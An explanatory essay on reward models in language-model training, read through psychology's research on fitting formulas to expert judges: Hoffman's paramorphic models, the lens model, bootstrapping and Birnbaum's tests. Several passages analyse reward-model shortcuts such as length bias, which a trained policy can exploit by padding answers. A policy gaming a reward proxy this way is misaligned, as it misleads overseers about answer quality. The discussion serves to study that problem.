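# When a learned model of human preference matches outputs but not the underlying reasoning

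## What does it mean to match a judge's verdicts but not the reasoning?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the answers of another AI system. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train the network to predict which answer people chose. The developers then use the network's scores in place of human judgments to train a chatbot or other language model, and the network scores far more answers than anyone could read.

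Such a network can pick the same answers as people but arrive at its scores differently. Psychologists encountered this possibility decades earlier, when they fitted formulas to clinicians' verdicts. One of them, Paul Hoffman, used the term *paramorphic* in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) for a model that predicts a judge's verdicts but has not been shown to reach them the way the judge does. If reward models are paramorphic, their agreement with people on familiar cases is weak evidence that they will agree on unfamiliar ones.

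### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human comparisons they have collected, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose procedure others followed, OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

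A typical record in such a dataset contains a prompt, the answer a person chose and the answer they rejected, but not the reason for the choice. Some datasets add ratings or written critiques, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but plain pairs remain common because they are simple and fit a ready-made statistical model. The same textbook warns against treating the choices as ground truth. Two reasonable labellers may disagree, and a labeller may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

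The ready-made model is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives about 0.98. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the human choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

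Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measure. It adds that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss to minimise, but that it does not capture every source of variation in what people prefer.

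Adding a constant to every score is harmless. It is less harmless that the formula depends only on the scores, and not on what produced them. Two networks can produce the same gap for a pair of answers, one because of the facts in them and the other because of their tone, and incur the same penalty.

### From scores to a trained model

In the last step of the procedure, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's output probabilities diverge from those of the starting model. Lambert explains that they do this because the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and a policy that maximises it without restraint can get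 high scores for poor answers.

Developers can also train a model on people's behaviour without using scores. An *imitation learner* learns to reproduce examples of what people did. For a language model, the examples are good answers, and training raises the probability of each next word or word fragment given the text before it. Developers usually carry out the instruction-following step this way. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) calls the method behavioural cloning, an older name from robotics and control, and notes that it often precedes preference training. An imitation learner gets a specific answer to copy, while a model trained on preferences gets a signal about which of its own answers are better and which to avoid. The usual training signal in both cases leaves out the person's thinking.

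Preference training is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often reward correctness directly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released language model, describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a reward model for tasks that no checker can settle. Reward models are therefore often used where human opinion is the only standard available, which is also where it is hardest to notice that a model has reached the right verdict through the wrong reasoning.

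### Scores with and without reasons

Lambert treats the *scalar* reward model as the default design. Developers build one by attaching a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, with no explanation.

A *generative* reward model writes text instead. It typically receives a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison of them, and ends with a verdict such as "A". *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes how developers convert this into a number by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "A" at the point where it gave its verdict. Other designs, covered in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), produce a written critique and a separate numerical score.

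It is unsettled whether generative or scalar models agree better with people. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models rank answers significantly better than scalar ones after training on the same preference data, but Lambert's survey of published tests finds that they tend to do worse. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the best scalar model reached 69.97% accuracy on pairs and the best generative one 69.77%, though the generative entry was a large general-purpose model working from a prompt, and its rankings were much less consistent (16% against 58%). *RRC* also found that, despite their better ranking, generative models brought only marginal gains when they supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. This is partly because a model's probabilities often no longer work as a graded score once it has reasoned to a verdict.

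A generative reward model writes out reasons for its verdicts, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that these may be justifications after the fact. To address this, the developers of Step 3.5 Flash added a second model that cuts the training reward when their reward model reaches a correct preference through flawed logic.

### Hoffman's borrowed word

Hoffman wanted to describe how a clinician turns information about a patient into a judgment. He limited the information to a fixed list of *cues*, which are individual pieces of information that a judge or model can use, such as a test score. His simplest model was a weighted sum of the cues, with weights chosen to match one clinician's verdicts as closely as possible. For some judges, the fit was very close.

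He then argued that even with perfect prediction, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'". If X + Y, the sum of two cues, predicts a judge's verdicts with 95% accuracy, then the positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The first formula only requires adding two numbers, while the second also requires squaring, multiplying and taking a root. We cannot tell from the verdicts which procedure, if either, the judge used.

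The name comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, CaCO₃, but they have different crystal structures, so optical measurements can distinguish them where chemical analysis can't. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. (Hoffman says in a footnote that the word strictly applies only to calcite that formed from aragonite, which slowly changes into calcite.) Like the chemical formula, a formula fitted to a judge's verdicts can be correct without showing the underlying structure, which in this case is the judge's reasoning.

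The analogy is slightly stronger than Hoffman's claim. Mineralogists know from optical tests that the two structures differ, whereas Hoffman said only that it is not known how completely or accurately his formulas represent the clinicians' underlying process. Calling a model paramorphic therefore means that we lack evidence about whether it reasons as the judge does, and further tests could show that it does.

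It did not trouble Hoffman much that a model might match a judge's verdicts but not the reasoning. He defined "mental process" as a functional relationship between information and judgment, "nothing more", and held that a model need not resemble an actual state of affairs inside the person. He thought prediction and testable hypotheses were enough for science. Later researchers in judgment analysis, the study of human judgment through formulas of this kind, mostly kept that attitude. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) cite Hoffman for the point that hundreds of studies have produced useful models of judgment even if those models do not mirror the mental operations. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of such studies, uses "paramorphic representations" almost interchangeably with "bootstrapping models", which are formulas fitted to a judge's past verdicts and then used in the judge's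 place.

That attitude suits a formula applied to more patients of the same sort. It suits a reward model less well, because the policy keeps producing new text for it to score. Hoffman also knew every cue his judges had, because he wrote the list, whereas a reward model takes in raw text and nobody has listed what it might respond to. And he fitted one formula to one person, while a reward model usually fits the pooled choices of many labellers. If half of them choose for accuracy and half for brevity, the pooled score may not match anyone's reasoning. Even then, one can ask whether the model responds to the accuracy and brevity that the labellers chose for, or to something that merely accompanies those qualities.

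### Three grades of match

When someone says that a model matches a judge, the claim can have one of three strengths.

- *Agreement on a sample*: the model and the judge give the same verdicts on a set of cases that somebody has tested. Label accuracy, the share of comparisons on which a reward model picks the answer people preferred, measures this.
- *Behavioural equivalence*: the two give the same output for every possible input, including all the inputs that nobody will ever test.
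- *Mechanistic equivalence*: the two reach their outputs by the same internal steps, at a stated level of description.

A claim of mechanistic equivalence has to state its level of description, because a brain and a computer chip will never match part for part. They might still match at a coarser level, for example if both check an answer's facts and then mark it down for rudeness. Philosophers have long disputed which levels count. If the level is fine enough to determine the output, mechanistic equivalence guarantees behavioural equivalence, and behavioural equivalence guarantees agreement on any sample, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

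Hoffman's two formulas show both failures. When cue scores can be negative, the formulas are not behaviourally equivalent. If X is −3 and Y is 1, for example, the sum is −2 but the positive square root is +2. The formulas would still agree on every patient in a study where all the scores were positive. If negative scores are impossible, the formulas are behaviourally equivalent, but their arithmetic steps still differ.

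### Length and accuracy

Suppose that people always prefer the more accurate of two answers, and that in 95% of the training pairs the more accurate answer is also the longer one. A reward model that responds only to length could learn to favor the longer answer every time. On 1,000 new pairs with the same mix, it would pick the answer people preferred 950 times, for a label accuracy of 95%. It would be wrong on the other 50 pairs, where the more accurate answer is shorter, so the same model would score 0% on a test containing only such pairs.

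Training does penalise this shortcut. A length-only model minimises its Bradley–Terry penalty by always scoring the longer answer about 2.9 higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. Each of its 50 mistakes then adds 3.0 to the penalty and each of its 950 successes adds 0.05, so the mistakes account for three quarters of the total. A network able to recognise accuracy would reduce its penalty by doing so. Whether it learns to do this in training depends on how much harder accuracy is to detect than length, which is about as easy to detect as anything in a text.

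Noise in the labels makes the shortcut harder to spot. In the example, a model that responded only to accuracy would score 100%, so the length model's 95% might raise suspicion. If the labellers pick the less accurate answer on a random quarter of the pairs, the accuracy model's score drops to 75% and the length model's to 72.5%. The best models in *RMGAP* score near 70%, so a gap that small would not stand out.

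Real preference data are less lopsided. In the test set that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) used, the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so length alone would get a model only to about 58%. A length-biased model can still inflate its overall score on that majority, so the paper reports accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer was chosen and pairs where the shorter one was. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) subtracts the second accuracy from the first. The length-only model above would get 100 points, and the accuracy-only model 0.

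The same work describes a real case similar to the example, but with informativeness instead of length. The researchers tested models that judge answers to questions about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of the pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers removed pairs until that share reached 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

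Splitting the pairs by length can still miss a reward model that relies on both accuracy and length. Such a model might give two points to the more accurate answer in a pair and one point to the longer answer. The accurate answer then leads by 3 points when it is longer and by 1 when it is shorter. The model picks the right answer in every pair, so its length-bias figure is 0. The probability it assigns to the accurate answer does differ between the two groups, at 0.95 and 0.73, but label accuracy doesn't measure that difference. A policy trained against this model would still score higher by padding its answers.

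## How well can simple formulas reproduce expert judgment?

When experts judge from a short list of cues, as Hoffman's judges did, a weighted sum of those cues often predicts their judgments about as well as any method could, since experts do not always judge the same case the same way. More surprisingly, the weighted sum is often more accurate than the experts themselves.

### Cases, cues and weights

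*Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes how researchers apply the method to doctors. The researchers write a set of "paper patients" that share the same opening description and differ only in a few cues, such as pain or morning stiffness. The cue values come from real records or from a program that generates plausible ones. Each doctor then judges every case, for example by rating disease severity. Some studies include duplicate cases to measure how consistently a doctor judges the same case.

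The researchers then run a linear regression on one doctor's verdicts:

predicted verdict = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

The X's are the cues and the b's are weights. Regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual verdicts. Researchers usually report the fit as the correlation between predicted and actual verdicts, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the formula has no predictive value. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the verdicts that the formula accounts for, so a correlation of .8 corresponds to 64%. Regression also picks up chance patterns, especially with many cues and few cases, so careful studies test the formula on cases they didn't use to fit it.

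These results are useful only if doctors judge patients described on paper as they judge real ones. Kirwan and colleagues report three checks of this. In the first, rheumatologists rated patients in the clinic and rated the same observations on paper some weeks later, and the two sets of ratings typically correlated .9. In the second, on ear infections, agreement was lower but reasonable. In the third, the models' predictions of which tests 98 family practitioners would order correlated .74 with their choices in practice.

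The fitted weights can show where two judges differ. Kirwan and colleagues describe two rheumatologists who shared the care of the same patients. One weighted the patient's own overall assessment heavily, and the other ignored it. In another case, two clinicians choosing patients for a trial rated 90 patients described on paper, and their ratings correlated .63. After they spent an hour discussing their decisions, the correlation was .64. After they saw graphs of both sets of weights and talked for another hour, it rose to .76.

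Regression weights can mislead when cues overlap. In Hoffman's example, one cue correlates .4 with the verdicts, another correlates 0 with them, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. Regression assigns them weights of .8 and −.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Hoffman therefore multiplied each weight by that cue's correlation with the verdicts and divided the result by R². These *relative weights* sum to 1, and in the example they are 1 and 0.

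Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, credits Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, with the idea of fitting formulas to judges' decisions. In 1923, Wallace proposed using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

### Hoffman's judges

Two of Hoffman's judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles of nine cues. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated .948 with one judge's estimates and .829 with the other's. On a separate sample of profiles, the correlations were .937 and .837.

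Whether .829 is a good fit depends on how consistent the judge was, because no formula can predict random variation in verdicts. The correlation between a judge's two rounds of verdicts is called the reliability. Even a perfect account of the judge's rule can correlate with either round only up to the square root of the reliability. The first judge's reliability was .876, so the highest possible correlation was about .94. The weighted sum had already reached that limit, so a more complicated formula could explain essentially nothing more.

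The other judge's reliability was .836, which puts the ceiling at about .91. Dividing .829 by that ceiling gives .907, whose square is about .82. The weighted sum therefore failed to account for roughly 18% of the consistent variation in this judge's verdicts. Hoffman concluded that the linear formula was less appropriate for this judge.

His other example is a counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. D described a fairly complicated rule. A high rating generally required high scores on at least two of three scales (exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality) and an average or low score on abasement. The other four scales worked in pairs, and a pair mattered only when both its scores were extreme.

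Hoffman built a formula to match D's description. It had four single cues and two products, one for each pair, and it discounted scores near the average. Its correlation with D's ratings was .88 (77% of the variation), while a plain weighted sum of the scores reached .91 (83%). Hoffman stressed that this was a single case. A product is also only one way to express "both scores must be extreme" in arithmetic, so the result is stronger evidence against that formula than against D's description.

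### The lens model

A formula can closely fit a judge's verdicts even when the judge is wrong, so researchers who also want to study accuracy need to know the true outcomes. They usually organise such studies around the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, in which the cues sit like a lens between the true outcome and the judge's verdict. They fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the verdicts.

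*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the lens model with Hillel Einhorn's study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The cues were features of biopsy slides, the verdict was a pathologist's rating of severity, and the outcome was how many months the patient survived.

The lens model equation breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

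r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- *r*, achievement, is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes.
- *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues (e stands for environment).
- *Rs* is the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum fitted to them (s stands for subject, meaning the judge). Hoffman's .948 and .829 are values of Rs.
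- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights rank cases much as the best weights would.
- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two weighted sums. It is positive when the judge picks up something real that both sums miss, such as a pattern among the cues or a fact that isn't on the list.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of data. If the verdicts and the outcomes are each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, each can be split into the part that its weighted sum predicts and an error. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Rs for the verdicts and Re for the outcomes, and the errors have √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²). The predicted parts contribute G·Re·Rs to the correlation between verdicts and outcomes, and the errors contribute the term with C. There are no other terms,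 because regression errors are uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues.

*Determinants of linear judgment*, in its 2007 version, pools 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual verdicts. (The published abstract counts 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The average values were:

| Term | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement, r | .55 |
| Matching, G | .81 |
| Predictability of the outcome, Re | .79 |
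| Fit to the judge, Rs | .80 |
| Correlation of the errors, C | .05 |

A simple formula thus accounts for around 64% of the variation in a typical judge's verdicts. Most of the tasks were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues, but Rs was no lower in tasks with more than three, so the extra cues did not make people harder to predict. They did make people weight the evidence less accurately, with G averaging .71 in those tasks and .88 in the simpler ones.

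Researchers often call Rs "consistency", which can mislead. An erratic judge has a low Rs, but so does a perfectly consistent judge whose rule is not a weighted sum. Researchers can tell the two apart only by giving judges the same cases more than once, as in Hoffman's study.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

In *bootstrapping*, the formula fitted to a judge's verdicts replaces the judge. (Statisticians use the same name for an unrelated method of resampling data.) The formula's predictions are an exact weighted sum of the cues, so Rs becomes 1, the term with C disappears, and the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes is G·Re.

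If C is 0 and G, Re and Rs are all .8, the judge achieves .8 × .8 × .8 = .51 and the model achieves .8 × .8 = .64. The model does better without any information about the outcomes because it applies the judge's weights the same way every time, even if they are flawed.

The general formula for the model's advantage is:

G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first part is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the weighted sum, and the second is the accuracy the judge gains when those departures happen to match the truth. With the three terms at .8, C would have to be above .36 for the judge to be more accurate than the weighted sum, but its average in the meta-analysis was .05.

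*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The task should have been hard for weighted sums, because clinicians believed the two groups differed in complex patterns of scores.

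The psychologists' ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses on average, and their models' predictions correlated .31. The model did better than the psychologist it was based on in 25 of 29 cases. Models fitted on only a tenth of the patients still did better in 72% of comparisons on the rest, so overfitting does not explain the result.

Goldberg's averages show where the gain came from. G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was .77 and C was .08. The psychologists lost about .07 by applying their own weighted sums inconsistently, and their clinical insight into things the sums missed got back a little under .05.

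Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average rating correlated .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model fitted to the averages did slightly worse, at .33, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation that a model could remove.

Something similar may happen with reward models. Where each comparison has one person's label, a reward model may smooth out lapses of attention, and some of its disagreements with the labels will be improvements, even though they count as mistakes when measuring label accuracy. But the model can only smooth out errors that vary from case to case. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. If labellers tend to favour answers that sound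 confident, a model fitted to their choices will tend to favour them too, and more consistently.

### Equal and random weights

One explanation of bootstrapping is that the formula keeps the judge's expertise and leaves out the noise. Dawes pointed out that comparing the judge with the formula can't establish this. If the judge's weights contain valuable expertise, they should also do better than weights from another source.

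Dawes and Bernard Corrigan therefore tried random weights. They set the direction of each cue in advance, so that a higher value always pointed to a higher outcome, put the cues on a common scale, and drew the size of each weight at random. They did this 10,000 times for each of five datasets. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the true outcomes, averaged over judges or random draws where there were several.

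| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

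The models of the judges beat the judges in every row, as bootstrapping predicts. But random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better than both in all five rows. On three of the four tasks with figures for new cases, equal weights also beat weights fitted to real outcomes. Regression needs a lot of data to estimate weights well, and Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to overtake equal ones.

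This is because moderate changes in the weights have little effect on the ranking of cases. If cues X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80, even though their weights are reversed. The agreement is higher when the cues correlate positively, as test scores usually do. Adding cues together also improves prediction. If four uncorrelated cues each correlate .3 with an outcome, their sum correlates .6 with it.

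A weighted sum can approximate many rules that are not sums, as long as increasing any one cue always moves the answer in the same direction. In the ellipse task, experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and greyness, using the formula ij + jk + ik, which multiplies the cues in pairs. Adding the three cues still gave a correlation of .97 with the true values.

So in these studies, most of the benefit of bootstrapping came from adding up the cues consistently, and little came from the judges' particular weights. Dawes thought that experts' skill lay in knowing which cues to look for and whether each one predicted a higher or lower outcome. In Einhorn's study, pathologists' overall severity ratings had essentially no correlation with how long the 193 patients survived, yet the slide features they had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them. A bootstrapped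 model didn't help, because it consistently applied the pathologists' own poor weights. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, put its advantage over the pathologists at −.01.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, similarly found that consistently applied random weights outperformed expert judgment in three hiring datasets with 847 people in total.

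### How general is the effect?

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. On average the officers classified 74% correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their models. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios were heavily skewed by a few extreme values, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again. This time 72% of the models beat their officers. Only the scale of the ratios had changed, so a model's failure to match a judge can come from how researchers encode the information.

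Later meta-analyses support the effect but suggest it is modest. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, the models' average correlation with the outcomes was .64, compared with .55 for the judges. The models' advantage was .11 over novices but only .01 over experts. Experts had a higher C than novices (.17 compared with .03), so more of what the weighted sum missed in their judgments was valid. With the other terms in the lens model equation at the experts' averages, experts would match their models at a C of about .23.

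Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges got feedback or could learn during the task, arguing that people seldom get such feedback in real life. In the remaining 35 studies, which covered 52 tasks, the model's average advantage was .07, and the model was ahead in 42 tasks. The advantage was again larger for novices (.12) than for experts (.03).

They also estimated the effect after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, which raised it to .23 across 44 tasks. In that analysis, experts gained more than novices. This reversal appears on those 44 tasks even without the full correction, so it may be partly due to the choice of tasks or the method of combining the figures. We can be fairly confident that models of judges usually do at least as well as the judges, but not that experts benefit less than novices.

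### The broken leg

In nearly all of these comparisons, the judge and the formula work from the same cues. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout include this condition in their Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, the rule that statistical formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts "when based on the same evidence". Outside the laboratory, a judge may know something that the formula leaves out.

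The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the modern debate between clinicians and formulas, gave the standard example of when a clinician should override a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain person will go to the movies, but a clinician knows that this person has just broken a leg. The clinician should override the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs.

Adding a cue for broken legs is hard because they are rare. If one person in a thousand has a broken leg, a study of 100 people has about a 90% chance of including none, which would leave regression with no data for estimating the cue's weight. Many other rare facts would also keep someone at home. People can recognise that these facts matter without having seen an example in the data, because they understand what going to the movies involves.

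The lens model studies offer some indirect evidence about such cases. *Determinants of linear judgment* separates tasks in which researchers gave judges the cue values from tasks in which judges had to work out the values, and often the cues, themselves. C averaged .03 when researchers supplied the cues and .13 when judges found them, and the model's advantage fell from .10 to .05. The meta-analysis takes the higher C as a sign that judges were using information missing from the researchers' formulas. That would include the occasional broken leg, but also ordinary cues that the researchers had overlooked.

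Meehl nevertheless thought that clinicians should override a formula only very rarely. A case can seem like a broken-leg exception when it isn't one. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors. Yet neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who could do better than the formula overall. The staff could see the formula's mistakes, but that did not mean they would have made fewer themselves.

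For a reward model, the decisive fact may well be in the text it reads. A medical answer might be clear, thorough and polite but recommend ten times the safe dose of a drug. A labeller who noticed the dose would reject the answer despite its other merits. A reward model trained on few such answers might give the dose little weight compared with the answer's many good qualities. If one pair in a thousand depended on a mistake of this kind, getting every one of them wrong would lower the model's label accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

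## Can a close fit, or the judge's own account, show how a judgment was made?

Hoffman's two formulas, X + Y and the positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, fit a judge's verdicts equally well as long as the sum is never negative. Hoffman pointed out that choosing between them requires some criterion other than prediction. Most rival formulas make different predictions and one fits better, but the better-fitting formula is not always closer to what the judge did. Researchers have tried to learn more by designing the cases more carefully, recording what judges look at while they decide, and asking the judges how they decided.

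### When the wrong formula fits better

According to Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, two studies from 1971 took the formula that fitted people's judgments better to be the better account of how they judge. Hillel Einhorn had 37 people rank hypothetical jobs by attractiveness, and a formula that multiplied the cues fitted 32 of them better than a weighted sum did. Goldberg made the same comparison for 29 clinicians who were telling psychosis from neurosis, and the weighted sum fitted all 29 better.

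Birnbaum tried the method on invented verdicts, where the true rule was known. The first set depends on two cues, X₁ with eight levels and X₂ with three:

| | X₁ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| X₂ = 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| X₂ = 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

The verdicts follow the rule 30 + (X₁ − 6)(4 − X₂), with no noise. Although this rule multiplies the cues, the weighted sum correlates more strongly with the verdicts (.930) than Einhorn's multiplicative formula, a·X₁ᵇ·X₂ᶜ, does (.899).

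The weighted sum fits the verdicts closely because most of their variation comes from each cue's average effect. The variance of the 24 verdicts is 26. The average effect of X₁ contributes 21 and that of X₂ contributes 1.5, which leaves only 3.5 that depends on how the cues combine. A sum can therefore reach a correlation of √(22.5/26), or .930, without representing the multiplication. Einhorn's formula does multiply, but it assumes that each scale's zero is a true zero. It therefore predicts that X₂ makes no difference when X₁ is 0, but in the table this happens when X₁ is 6.

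Birnbaum's second set of verdicts produces the opposite mistake. Each cue takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the verdict starts at 14 and rises by one point each time either cue doubles. This rule only adds, but the multiplicative formula correlates .998 with the verdicts and the weighted sum only .933. In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a cue has the same effect, but here the step from 8 to 16 adds one point, the same as the step from 1 to 2. The multiplicative formula is fitted as a sum of logarithms, which happens to suit a rule based on doublings.

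People often respond to numbers such as incomes in roughly this way, so Birnbaum thought the second mistake could be common in practice. Income was one of the cues in Einhorn's job study. Goldberg had suggested entering more formulas in the contest. One of his five takes the logarithm of each cue before adding, and it would have fitted the second set perfectly. None of the five would have identified the rule behind the first set.

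### Crossing lines and overlapping cues

Plotting the verdict against one cue, with a separate line for each level of the other cue, reveals both rules. If the judge adds, the lines are parallel, because a change in one cue has the same effect whatever the other cue is. In Birnbaum's second set, raising X₂ from 1 to 16 always adds 4 points. In the first set, raising X₂ from 1 to 3 adds 10 points when X₁ is 1, adds nothing when X₁ is 6, and subtracts 4 when X₁ is 8. These lines cross, which no weighted sum can produce, however one rescales the cues.

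The plot requires a *factorial design*, in which every level of one cue appears with every level of the other. Real-life cases seldom have this design because cues tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a researcher working with the table above finds only eight cases, in which X₂ is 1 when X₁ is 1 to 3, 2 when X₁ is 4 or 5, and 3 when X₁ is 6 to 8. The two cues now correlate .94, and the weighted sum's correlation with the verdicts rises from .930 to .976, although the rule has not changed. The researcher also can't draw the plot, because no two levels of X₂ share a value of X₁.

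Datasets of human preferences have the same weakness wherever good qualities tend to occur together, as accuracy and length did in the earlier example. A factorial test would also need answers that separate these qualities, such as accurate but short or long but inaccurate ones, and someone usually has to write those on purpose.

Collecting more ordinary cases is an inefficient way to find out how a judge decides. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compared five rules for picking the better of two options from three cues, ranging from a full weighted sum to relying on a single cue. The rules differed less in accuracy when the cues overlapped or the outcome was hard to predict, and they disagreed on only 8–30% of the cases examined. In the remaining cases the rules agreed, so a judge's choice couldn't show which one the judge was using.

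Crossing lines also appear in real judgments that a weighted sum fits almost perfectly. Birnbaum (1976), in *Intuitive Numerical Prediction*, trained 53 students to predict a number from hints that were either weak (a correlation of .447 with the number) or strong (.894). The students learned each kind of hint separately, with feedback, and then made predictions from pairs of hints without feedback. They knew that the two hints in a pair were independent, so the best strategy was to give each hint a fixed weight and add the results.

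A weighted sum correlated .98 with the students' average predictions, but they weren't adding. The fitted weight of a weak hint was .064 when it came with another weak hint and .035 when it came with a strong one. Of the 53 students, 47 showed this pattern, including 18 of the 20 who were taking a statistics course. A weighted average explains it:

prediction = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

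The s's are the values that each hint suggests, s₀ is the person's guess without any hint, and the w's are weights. The fitted weights were 1 for the initial guess, 1.64 for a weak hint and 5.21 for a strong one. A weak hint's share of the total weight is 62% when it is the only hint, 38% beside another weak hint and 21% beside a strong one.

If Birnbaum had tested only pairs of weak hints, the students' weighting would have looked nearly optimal, because the best possible weight was .067 and theirs was .064. The averaging formula correlated .995 with the predictions, but Birnbaum cautioned against preferring it for that reason. Its advantage is that it predicts how the weights change from one kind of pair to another. It passed a harder test than the weighted sum did, but it is still a formula fitted to verdicts. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of the field by Slovic, Fischhoff and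 Lichtenstein (1977), likewise cautions that the mechanism underlying an algebraic model may look quite different from the formula.

### Two stockbrokers

Factorial designs grow quickly with the number of cues. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, asked a stockbroker to list the facts he needed before recommending a stock. The broker named 11, including near-term prospects, the ratio of price to earnings and the trend in sales volume. If each fact has two levels, such as up or down, there are 2,048 possible companies. Slovic chose 128 of them that still let him separate the effects of each fact and each pair of facts, assuming that larger combinations hardly matter. The broker and a colleague rated all 128 at home, which took each of them about ten hours.

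The first broker had recruited the second as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated only .32. Individual facts accounted for 72% of the variance in the first broker's ratings and 80% in the second's. Combinations of facts added 7% and 5%. Slovic argued that these percentages understate the importance of combinations, because variance depends on the square of an effect, which makes small effects look even smaller relative to large ones. Measured by how far they moved the average rating, combinations made up 27% of the total effect for one broker and 19% for the other.

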